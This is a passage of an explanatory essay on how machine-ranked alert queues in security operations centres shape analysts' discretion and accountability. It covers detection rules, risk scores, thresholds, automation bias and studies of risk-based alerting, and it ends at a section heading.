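# Machine-ranked alert queues in security operations: their effect on analysts' discretion and on accountability

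## How an alert reaches an analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It works largely from alerts, notices from detection software that some recorded activity may be an attack. A large centre can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, far more than its analysts can read, so software first merges and scores them, sorts them into a queue and closes some before anyone has looked. By the time an analyst sees an alert, software has therefore already done part of the triage, which is deciding whether an alert deserves investigation and how soon.

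Machine-learned ranking is now a standard feature of mainstream products. In January 2026, Microsoft began giving each incident in its Defender security suite a priority score from 0 to 100, with an explanation (Redmondmag, *New Microsoft Machine Learning Tools Target Alert Fatigue in Defender XDR Platform*, 2026). An analyst working down such a queue still exercises judgement, but only over the incidents they reach. If a real attack sits unread near the bottom, the analyst on duty has made no decision about it, and the people who wrote the rule or set the cut-off may not know about it.

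### From log record to alert

Suppose somebody on an office computer runs certutil, a Windows tool for handling security certificates, to re-encode a file as plain text. Administrators have ordinary reasons to do this, but intruders also do it to disguise data before sending it out. If the right logging is switched on, Windows records the new process, including the program's name and the full command.

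That record has to reach the SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from across the network and searches them in one place. Many records never arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), written with partner agencies, gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers and so has a blind spot over the other two. Some gaps are deliberate, since most SIEM vendors charge by the volume of logs and the same guidance recommends filtering logs before they go in.

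The platform checks the records that arrive against its detection rules, which are standing queries. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reproduces a rule for this event, written in Sigma, a shared format that other software translates into each SIEM's query language. The rule fires when the command line contains "-encode" and either the program's path ends in certutil.exe or its original file name is CertUtil.exe. It tests each record independently of the others, and a match produces an alert. The rule's level, or severity score, is "medium". This rates how serious the alert would be if it were real, and it is the same for a receptionist's laptop as for a payroll server. The file includes a warning that legitimate use will trigger the rule.

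This rule will miss an intruder who encodes the file with another tool. A looser rule would catch more variants, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of attacks add significantly to analysts' workload.

Alerts can also come from behavioural analytics, which scores users or machines by how far they depart from their own or their peers' usual pattern. It is a form of anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson distinguished this from signature detection, which looks for patterns that somebody has described in advance. Behavioural analytics might flag an accountant who runs certutil for the first time but not an administrator who runs it weekly. The Australian Signals Directorate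 warns that if an intruder is already inside while the platform is learning what is usual, the platform may accept the intruder's activity as normal.

### In the queue

Related alerts often reach the analyst as a bundle. Microsoft Defender combines them into an incident because, according to Microsoft, some activity looks clearly malicious only once the pieces are connected. Grouping can also lose information. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the network monitor folds many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary. An attacker who scans 200 machines produces one alert that doesn't list them. The researchers could identify a target machine for only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from raw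 connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years.

The alert then receives a risk score, which draws on its context as well as its severity. According to Microsoft's documentation, the inputs to its model include the importance of the machine, the rarity of the alert type and the attack technique involved. The company trains the model on anonymised real-world data and runs it over every alert, including alerts from customers' own rules and from other vendors' products. The certutil alert has medium severity on every machine, but its risk score can be high on one and low on another. UC Today's *Microsoft Defender Rolls Out AI-Powered Incident Prioritizer to Tackle SOC Alert Fatigue* reports that scores above 85 appear in red, scores from 15 to 85 in orange and scores below 15 in grey.

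The alert then goes to a first-tier analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the first tier does initial triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for threats and does forensic work. For the certutil alert, the first-tier analyst would want to know whose account ran the command, which file it encoded and whether that machine does this every night. The analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it.

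Some alerts never reach an analyst. A threshold hides everything under a chosen score, and automatic closure marks alerts as harmless and resolved without a person reading them. KQL Search's *Auto Close Low Priority Score Incidents*, a practitioner's script, combines the two by resolving Defender incidents below a score the customer picks, and it tags them so that somebody can find them later. At the Illinois centre, a router automatically blocks the offending address for the most recognisable alerts, which dealt with 44.9 per cent of alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

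Suppression happens earlier, in the rule itself. Dhananjeyan and U describe a rule that fires when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer added an exception for any account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account. Since then the rule has not fired for any such account, whatever the reason for the deletion. Investigators can still search for an alert that a threshold hides, but a suppressed event leaves at most the original log record, for as long as the organisation keeps it.

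| Step | What drops out of an analyst's view | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Log collection | Activity on systems that send no logs | Platform owner, with IT administrators |
| Rule wording | Attacks that the rule does not describe | Vendor or community authors; in-house detection engineers |
| Suppression | Matches in the excepted circumstance | Rule maintainers and detection engineers, often after analysts complain |
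| Grouping | Separate alerts, and sometimes their details | Vendor, through the product's design; engineers who configure it |
| Scoring | Nothing by itself; it feeds the steps below | Vendor, where the model comes with the product |
| Ordering | Whatever the shift does not reach | Vendor's default; analysts can re-sort |
| Threshold | Everything under the cut-off | SOC manager or detection engineer |
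| Automatic closure | Alerts that the software resolved | SOC manager, or an outside provider |

The boundaries vary between organisations. Under the Australian guidance, every platform should have a named "System Owner" who authorises changes to it. In a companion document for executives, the Australian Signals Directorate advises those who outsource the work to look closely at how the contract divides responsibility and liability for detecting incidents. A system owner can approve or refuse a threshold, but a vendor's model arrives already trained. In its managed service, Microsoft applies its own classifier before its analysts look at the queue, and says this removes half the noise. First-tier analysts have the least control of anyone in the table. They can choose what to open next, give a verdict on it, and ask someone else to change a rule.

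### Counting mistakes

A true positive is an alert about a real attack; a false positive is an alert about harmless activity. A false negative is a real attack that a system or person judged harmless, whether no rule fired or somebody closed the alert. Two ratios summarise these counts:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that are real.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real attacks that the system caught.

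Many alerts fit this scheme badly. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that practitioners distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches its rule but legitimate activity explains it. For example, a rule for vulnerable versions of Java fires correctly, but the organisation ignores the alert because an old system needs that version.

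Of the 14.4 million alerts from the later period of the Illinois data, Yang and colleagues traced 1,114, or 0.01 per cent, to successful attacks. Another 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were benign triggers. They could not classify the remaining 24 per cent, which may include missed attacks. The precision of these alerts is therefore about 0.01 per cent if only successful attacks count as real, and about 27 per cent if failed attempts count too.

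The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them from one. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in itself triggered no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, at 03:44, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11. Recall looks better than precision, but network alerts still revealed only seven of the eleven successful attacks the centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. Users or other parties and tools found the other four. Better ranking of the network alerts would not have helped there, because there were no relevant alerts to rank.

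Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide in these conditions. Software that closed all 14.4 million alerts would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time, if only closing an alert from a known successful attack counts as an error. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) rejects the measure for this reason. It also shows that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several incompatible quantities, some of them computed from missed attacks.

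### Why nobody reads everything

The Illinois centre received an average of 134,738 network alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and 24,965 a day in the later period, after it had improved its rules and begun automatic blocking. Erbacher's staffing estimate assumes that an analyst handles twelve alerts an hour. At that rate, reading 50,000 alerts, a round figure between the two averages, would take about 520 eight-hour shifts for each day of alerts. If 0.01 per cent of alerts were connected with successful attacks, those shifts would find about five. Most days would have none, because such alerts are clustered. In the later period they fell on three days out of 578.

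After automatic blocking, the centre's nine staff still had about 13,764 alerts a day to handle. If all nine read alerts for eight hours without a break, they would get through 864. Without a score to rank the alerts, arrival time or habit will determine which ones they read.

The Illinois network is unusually open, with researchers connecting from all over the world, which makes attacks harder to tell from ordinary use. In a survey by the security company FireEye that Erbacher cites, 37 per cent of executives at large enterprises reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 alerts would take three or four analyst shifts a day, which a modest team could manage. The case for machine selection depends on alert volume, and a centre should know its own volume before accepting that it has no choice.

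Better detectors would help less than one might expect, for a reason that Axelsson set out in 2000. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion, P(I), is then 2 in 100,000. What an analyst wants to know is P(I|A), the chance of an intrusion given an alert, and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

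P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Here P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alerts are still false. If it catches 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, about 42 per cent are false. If it produces 100 false alarms a day, against two intrusions, only about 2 per cent of its alerts are real. Harmless events so outnumber attacks that the false alarm rate outweighs everything else in the formula. The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the detector fires, but the detector then misses more intrusions.

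Axelsson chose his probabilities by judgement, as he acknowledged, and his model treats each event as a separate yes-or-no question. Combining evidence across events can change the odds, which is the best argument for grouping and ranking alerts. The Illinois data may offer an example, since the machines involved in all three later attacks showed unusually rare combinations of alerts, but three cases are too few to base a method on. Still, measurements show that real attacks are scarce, much as Axelsson assumed.

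### Automation bias

Analysts cannot avoid relying on the selection, so it matters how people respond when a usually reliable aid is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it did not flag, without enough checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as a recommendation to close a real alert, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

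In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was 94.

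Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid's users did much worse on the events it missed, but a manager looking only at the totals would reasonably have kept it.

The participants were students in a flight simulation, not security analysts, but experience may offer little protection. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency about automation occurs when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and cannot be overcome by simple practice. Omission errors are also harder to avoid with a queue than in the simulator. Skitka's students had the gauges on the screen throughout, and anyone who looked could catch what the aid had missed. An analyst whose queue stops at a threshold has to search for the alerts below it, with no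 prompt to do so and several hundred other alerts waiting.

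## The conceptual case: ranking as control over what gets decided

An alert that nobody reads goes uninvestigated, even though no analyst decided to ignore it. Political scientists debated outcomes that nobody visibly decided long before security teams had ranked queues. Much of the argument that ranking alerts is a way of controlling what a SOC decides draws on their concepts.

### Control of the agenda

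In the early 1960s, many American political scientists studied power by watching who got their way in local decisions. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that this approach missed "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A group that keeps a complaint off the council's agenda never has to win a vote on it. More generally, influencing decisions by controlling which matters come up for decision is called agenda-setting.

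A ranked queue fits the original idea only loosely. For Bachrach and Baratz, A has power over B only if the two want different things, B gives way, and B does so out of fear of a sanction. Their example is an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power. A scoring model involves no threat, and the vendor, the SOC manager and the analyst all want to catch intruders. Bachrach and Baratz's earlier wording, from 1962, which the online course provider FutureLearn quotes, fits better. Under it, anyone who creates barriers to the public airing of conflicts, "consciously or unconsciously", has power.

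So we can claim only that whoever controls the list influences the outcome, whether or not they mean to. Interests can still differ. A manager under pressure to cut costs benefits from a short queue in a way that the analyst on duty during a breach does not. Agenda-setting is also easier to study in a SOC than in a town, because a SOC that keeps its hidden alerts can count them, while nobody can list every issue a town council never discussed.

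### From front-line staff to designers

Discretion is a person's freedom to choose among permitted actions using their own judgement. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that officials such as welfare workers and police officers have so much discretion that they effectively make policy. The routines they invent to cope with uncertainty and work pressure become, in practice, what the state does. A first-tier analyst who has learned to close every alert about old Java versions in ten seconds makes policy in much the same way.

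Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers reduced this discretion in two Dutch public services. Officials who awarded student grants used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officers could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Discretion over traffic fines also shrank, as cameras replaced police officers who might have let a driver off with a warning. A central office now sends out most fines without anyone looking at the case.

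In their account, discretion moved to the system designers, who choose how to define vague terms and how to connect one process to another. The designers of the grants system had to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

Bovens and Zouridis call an organisation "screen-level" when staff still handle cases but a computer narrows their choices, and "system-level" when computers handle routine cases alone. A SOC is screen-level for alerts that analysts reach and system-level for alerts that software hides or closes. Dutch students received decisions by letter and could object, and an official would then look at the case. But no one is notified when software hides an alert, and the intruder has no reason to report it, so the organisation may learn of a mistake only when it discovers the damage.

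Applying these arguments about public officials to private SOC staff is an inference. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether it holds for policing or nursing. No statute defines what an analyst should treat as suspicious, and intruders change their methods to avoid detection, which grant applicants mostly don't do. SOCs resemble those agencies in the volume of cases they handle and in how few people write the rules for handling them.

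### N alerts and time for K

The argument is easier to test in a formal version. Suppose N alerts arrive in a shift and the analysts have time to read K of them. Software gives every alert a score, hides those below a threshold t, and sorts the rest from highest to lowest. If the analysts work from the top, they read an alert only if

score ≥ t and rank ≤ K.

The remaining alerts go uninvestigated by the end of the shift, though no analyst chose that result. At the Illinois centre, N was about 13,764 alerts a day after automatic blocking, and K was at most 864. The analysts' discretion therefore covered about 6 per cent of the alerts. Whoever or whatever set the order determined which 12,900 went uninvestigated.

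Which of the two conditions matters depends on how many alerts clear the threshold. If 5,000 do and the analysts can read 864, the score determines which ones they read, and a small change to the threshold makes no difference. If 500 do, the analysts finish early, and only the threshold keeps them from reading more. A manager who lowers the threshold to give analysts more say should first check which situation the centre is in, because in the first one the change just lengthens a list that nobody finishes.

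Choosing how to score alerts means deciding what matters. Suppose the score is a weighted average of an alert's severity and the affected machine's importance, each from 0 to 100. Malware on a test machine has severity 90 and importance 10, while password guessing against the mail server has severity 40 and importance 80. With equal weights, the malware alert scores 50 and the password alert 60. If severity gets four-fifths of the weight, they score 74 and 48. When the analyst has time for only one alert, the weights determine which one gets read, even though the information about both is unchanged.

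The model is crude. Alerts take different amounts of time, and analysts don't always read them in order. Analysts also partly set K themselves, since they can read more alerts by reading each one less carefully. But even with all this, K stays far below N in a centre as busy as the one in Illinois.

### Order, exclusion and label

Ranking software influences analysts partly through the order of alerts, which affects which ones they reach and when. On a quiet day, when analysts have time to review every alert, order only causes delay, though delay can be harmful while an intruder is moving through the network. Analysts can see the order and re-sort the list.

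Exclusion removes an alert from the queue through a threshold, suppression or automatic closure. Even on a quiet day, an analyst with time to read further down the list will not find it.

A label is a colour, a priority number or a suggested verdict attached to an alert that the analyst does read. It leaves every option open but may change which one the analyst picks. How strongly order and labels sway people has to be measured in experiments.

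Products tend to combine sorting by score with showing the score to the analyst. Microsoft, for example, uses its priority score both to sort incidents and to colour-code them. A centre could in principle separate the two, perhaps by sorting on the score but hiding the number until the analyst has recorded a first opinion.

### The case for ranking

Every queue has an order, and without ranking software the Illinois staff would leave just as many alerts unread. First come, first served also sets an agenda, and a poor one, since it favours whatever happened early in the shift. This seems to merely restate the problem, but it does refute the complaint that ranking takes away a freedom analysts used to have, because they never had time to decide about all N alerts.

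An agenda set by a score fails differently from one set by chance, however. Suppose an intruder's method produces one alert a day for 20 days. If analysts read a random 864 of 13,764 alerts each day, the chance that they read at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − 864/13,764)^20, or about 73 per cent. If the score always puts that kind of alert below the cut, the chance is zero, however long the intruder stays. A good score would have put the alert at the top on the first day. But a ranking, unlike random selection, repeats its mistakes, so somebody has to look for them.

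A tested ranking may also be easier to justify than habit. It treats identical alerts alike at any hour, and engineers can rerun it on old data to see where it would have ranked known attacks, which they can't do with an analyst's judgment. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of officials' decisions improved strongly when expert systems fully supported them. The same research found most errors where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Those conditions seem closer to the ones in a SOC.

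Testing a ranking is difficult because analysts give verdicts only on alerts they read. If a centre evaluates its ranking on those verdicts alone, an attack ranked too low to be read never counts as a miss, and the ranking looks better than it is. Having analysts read a random sample from below the cut could correct this, but slowly. At Illinois about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, so a sample of 100 a day would include one roughly every four months on average, and less often if the ranking works. Reading the sample would also take more than a tenth of the staff's reading time. Staged attacks would give quicker results, but only for the kinds of attack someone thought to stage.

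The strongest objection is that analysts can work outside the queue. They can hunt for threats in the raw logs, re-sort the list or get a rule rewritten, and a skilled analyst may find threats that were ranked too low. But all this takes time from the same shift. If the Illinois staff spent a fifth of their hours hunting, K would fall from 864 to about 690. Re-sorting changes which K alerts they read, but leaves just as many unread. Rewriting a rule changes the agenda for every later shift. However, neither rewriting rules nor hunting is usually first-tier work, so this discretion belongs mostly to other staff, and first-tier analysts influence the agenda mainly by complaining about noise.

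### Who answers for an unread alert

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens narrows "accountability", often used as a vague term of praise, to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but Bovens argues that if none are possible, the actor is only providing information. Transparency is not enough either, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

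When the alert for a real attack ranks 9,000th, the analyst can explain what they did with the 864 alerts they read, but they made no choice about this one. The SOC manager set the threshold and the staffing, and can answer for both to an executive or a board. If the scoring model came with the product, people at the vendor chose its weights, and how much they must explain to the customer may depend on the contract. Microsoft supplies an explanation with each priority score, which may help an analyst. In Bovens's terms this is transparency rather than accountability, because the analyst cannot question the people who designed the model or impose any consequence on them.

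*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a similar gap in American government. Agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy equipment, and usually have no say in how a system treats uncertainty, whether it favours false positives or false negatives, or where its confidence thresholds lie. It cites Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction provided both its algorithm and details of how it was developed, and most had no record of the problem they wanted the model to solve.

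Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policy decisions, with expert reasoning and public participation. A private company doesn't owe the public a say in its choice of security software, so their argument for participation does not apply to it, but their argument for reasoning does. A threshold sets the balance between false positives and false negatives, and a company that never asked where the vendor set it cannot justify it later. The vendor may well have chosen better than the company would have, because it has seen attacks on many more networks, but the company still couldn't explain the choice.

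A common safeguard is to require a person to oversee the system. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require such oversight in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In the research reviewed, people often followed bad advice, and they typically made the outcome worse when they overrode an algorithm. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

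Green also argues that an oversight requirement can itself do harm, because it reassures everyone that a flawed system is safe to use and moves responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to operators who cannot change it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

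Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and experiments on lay people. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight by an unknown amount, and mentions a child-welfare office where staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. In some experiments, it helped to have people make a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's. But these remedies work only if people can see the case they are judging. An analyst meant to oversee a threshold sees only the alerts that passed it, so the argument is stronger for excluded alerts than for the recommendations Green mostly discusses.

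Green cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator's position in an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. SOC records can encourage this. The log shows the name of an analyst who closed an alert that the software labelled as probably harmless, and the time, but it may not name anyone if a threshold hid the alert. An investigator working from the log will therefore find analysts' mistakes more easily than those of the managers responsible for the threshold.

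### Recommendations and the cost of error

A label can also protect the person who follows it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this among bail judges in Kentucky, who decided by telephone, in a few minutes, whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. From March 2011, the state used a fixed checklist to score each defendant's risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court, and a court officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

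Albright compared about 131,000 cases across risk levels, before and after the law. Decisions not to require money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, but did not rise similarly in high-risk cases. Some of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them part of every decision. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

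Albright explains the results in terms of blame. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. The recommendation makes the visible mistake less damaging to the judge because, as Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), some of the blame may go to the legislature. The results fit this account, but court data do not record motives, and judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid giving a reason.

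The cut-off was itself a policy choice, because the same scores could have supported a different one. The legislature recommended leniency for defendants who scored below 14 on a scale of 0 to 24, which covered 90 per cent of them. Judges had been lenient in only 32 per cent of cases. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

SOC analysts might respond as the judges did, but this is again an inference. Closing an alert resembles releasing a defendant, since a mistake may come to light through serious harm. But second-tier colleagues also notice when an analyst wastes their time by escalating too much, so analysts face pressure in both directions. If Albright's explanation holds, a "probably harmless" label makes closing an alert less risky for the analyst, even when it adds no new information about the alert.

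Albright contrasts bail decisions with housing lists for homeless people, where a score determines who gets one of a fixed number of homes. Judges have no such limit and can be lenient as often as they like. A SOC makes both kinds of decision. Analysts' reading time is fixed, so the ranking only determines which alerts they read, but they can close any number of those alerts. A SOC that adds suggested verdicts should check whether its analysts start closing a larger share of alerts, even if the ranking has not changed.

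## Tests of risk scores on recorded alerts

In a busy SOC, the ranking determines which alerts analysts read, so its value depends on how often it puts alerts from real attacks near the top. Researchers can test this without analysts. They score a set of recorded alerts in which someone has marked those caused by attacks, then check how high the marked alerts rank.

The simplest scores do not learn from analysts' past decisions. People decide in advance what makes an alert worrying, and software does the arithmetic.

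### Severity levels

Whoever writes a detection rule chooses its severity level from a short list. Elastic, which makes a SIEM platform, defines four levels in its *Common rule settings*. Low alerts usually aren't incidents, but several together can be suspicious. Medium alerts require investigation, high alerts require immediate investigation, and critical alerts mean that an incident has very likely occurred.

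Many definitions of severity cover both how serious an alert would be and how likely it is to be real. Sigma keeps its critical level for cases "in which probability borders certainty", according to the programming documentation site Docs.rs. Sublime Security's *Rule Severity* describes severity as impact weighted by confidence. Emerging Threats' *Rules Severities* uses the stage of the attack instead, so scanning is often minor, an attempt to break in is major, and a probable break-in is critical. A SOC that sorts alerts by severity when its rules come from several sources is comparing levels that mean different things.

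To add or average levels, software must convert them to numbers, and vendors choose different ones. An example configuration from the software company TeskaLabs sets low at 30 and high at 70, while Elastic suggests up to 21 for low and 48 to 73 for high. The difference hardly matters while analysts read alerts one by one, but it can reverse the order once software adds the alerts' numbers together.

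### Risk-based alerting

Jim Apger and Stuart McIntosh proposed risk-based alerting in 2018 at a conference of the software company Splunk. Each alert adds risk points to the machine or user it concerns, and analysts review that machine or user only when the points pass a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account or heavy outbound traffic might not deserve attention alone, but all three on one computer within a day may mean that malware is sending data out.

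At later Splunk conferences, one SOC that had adopted the method reported that its true positive rate had risen from 7 to 33 per cent, and another reported that it had cut its alerts by 80 per cent. But hiding attacks from analysts also reduces alerts, and these figures don't show whether that happened.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. They collected twelve rules for combining alerts from Splunk's guides and conference talks, and found that ten of them rested on three assumptions about how attacks differ from harmless activity. They added two assumptions of their own. The five hypotheses are:

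- Rule level: a higher severity level means higher risk. Sigma's five levels, from informational to critical, become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
- Accumulation: many alerts on one machine within a short time mean higher risk.
- Variety: alerts from many different rules on one machine mean higher risk. A misconfigured program tends to set off the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several steps sets off several.
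- Rarity: an alert of a type that seldom occurs means higher risk.
- Aperiodicity: alerts at irregular times mean higher risk, because scheduled jobs cause many false alerts at regular ones.

For each hypothesis, a small program called a module gives every alert a score between 0 and 1. The combined score is a weighted average:

risk = w₁ × level + w₂ × accumulation + w₃ × variety + w₄ × rarity + w₅ × aperiodicity

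The weights add up to 1. The researchers searched for the best weights on each of their datasets, and these averaged 0.12, 0.24, 0.44, 0.10 and 0.10.

All the modules except rule level take into account other alerts within a time window. The researchers mostly used a triangular window centred on the alert being scored, which gives more weight to alerts closer in time. In an hour-long window, an alert 15 minutes away has half the weight of a simultaneous one, and an alert 30 minutes away has none.

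With these weights, accumulation and variety make up 68 per cent of the score, and both depend on what else happened on the same machine. An attack that produces one isolated alert therefore gets a low score. If those two modules score it near zero, the other three can bring its total to about 0.32 at most, whereas the researchers scaled every module to average about 0.5.

### Three low alerts against one high

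Suppose the three suspicious events from earlier happen on machine A. The PDF reader crashes at 09:10, somebody creates a user account at 09:50, and a large transfer leaves the machine at 15:30. Each raises a low-severity alert. Machine B has one high-severity alert, at 11:00. For simplicity, the score here is the sum of a machine's alerts within the window.

| Setting | Machine A | Machine B | Comes first |
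|---|---|---|---|
| Low = 30, high = 70, one-day window | 90 | 70 | A |
| Low = 21, high = 73, one-day window | 63 | 73 | B |
| Low = 0.25, high = 0.75, one-day window | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| Low = 30, high = 70, best one-hour window | 60 | 70 | B |
| As in the first row, but A counts half because it is unimportant | 45 | 70 | B |

The first row uses the TeskaLabs numbers, the second the top of Elastic's ranges, and the third the values from the Uetz test. All three are reasonable ways to rate high as worse than low. But anyone choosing among them would also be deciding, without realizing it, whether three weak signs outweigh one strong one.

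The one-hour window leaves out the outbound transfer, the event that makes the morning's unusual activity a possible data theft. A longer window would include it, but would also collect more unrelated alerts on busy machines. Over a 30-day window, three low-severity alerts are unremarkable on most servers.

### Behavioural analytics

Unlike risk-based alerting, which starts with alerts that rules have raised, behavioural analytics can start earlier, with ordinary activity. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) tested a version of it on 27 days of successful Windows logins at a large company in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*. Securonix, which sells such software, funded the work.

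The baseline was a count of how many different machines each of 7,504 users logged in to each hour during the first 20 days. An intruder exploring a network with a stolen account may suddenly connect to many machines. The last seven days served as the test.

Next they put users into peer groups, because one person's history is often too short to show what is normal. They tried grouping people by their division in the personnel records and by which machines they used. The model then estimated an expected count for each group:

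y ~ Poisson(λ(h, d, g) × ψ(m, g))

Here y is the number of machines in an hour, and the Poisson distribution describes how such counts vary around their average. The average depends on the hour h, the weekday d, the group g and the login method m.

In the last step, the model measured deviation by calculating a range that should contain 99 per cent of counts and flagging any count above it.

A model without peer groups or times of day flagged 1.10 per cent of the 439,689 hourly counts in the test week. The best model flagged 0.57 per cent, which cuts the daily load from about 690 flags to about 360. Allowing for the hour and weekday, without peer groups, accounted for much of the improvement, lowering the rate to 0.70 per cent.

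Nobody knew whether the test week contained an attack, so Hawryluk and colleagues preferred the models that flagged least, a standard that a detector that never fires would meet perfectly. The results show that the model fits ordinary behaviour better and would give analysts less to read, but not whether it would catch an intruder. The researchers also excluded machine accounts, which the scheduled-task exception described earlier hides too, and users with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days.

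A simpler measure makes it easier to see how much the peer group matters. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes comparing a user's count with the group's median, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of members from that median:

deviation = (user's count − group median) / (MAD + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Suppose someone logs in to 14 machines. The deviation is 10 among accountants with a median of 4 and a MAD of 1, which is alarming, but only 0.67 among administrators with a median of 12 and a MAD of 3, which would draw no attention. If the personnel system still lists an accountant as an administrator, a thief could use the accountant's account without standing out.

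Finally, software combines several deviations into a score for the user or machine. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives a formula for this. When a new signal of weight w arrives, the current risk r becomes

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The risk can approach 1 but never exceed it, and it halves every six hours. A signal's weight, w, shrinks as its rule fires more often. In the version Canale recommends, w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal that scores 0.9 from a rule that fires 20 times a day gets a weight of 0.3.

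Four such signals in quick succession raise the risk to 0.76, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the same signals arrive six hours apart, the risk decays between them, so it reaches only 0.45 after the fourth and never passes 0.46, however long the pattern continues. An intruder who works slowly enough therefore never triggers an alert. A slower decay would catch them, but it would also let the risk from harmless anomalies build up for days.

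### The test on eight datasets

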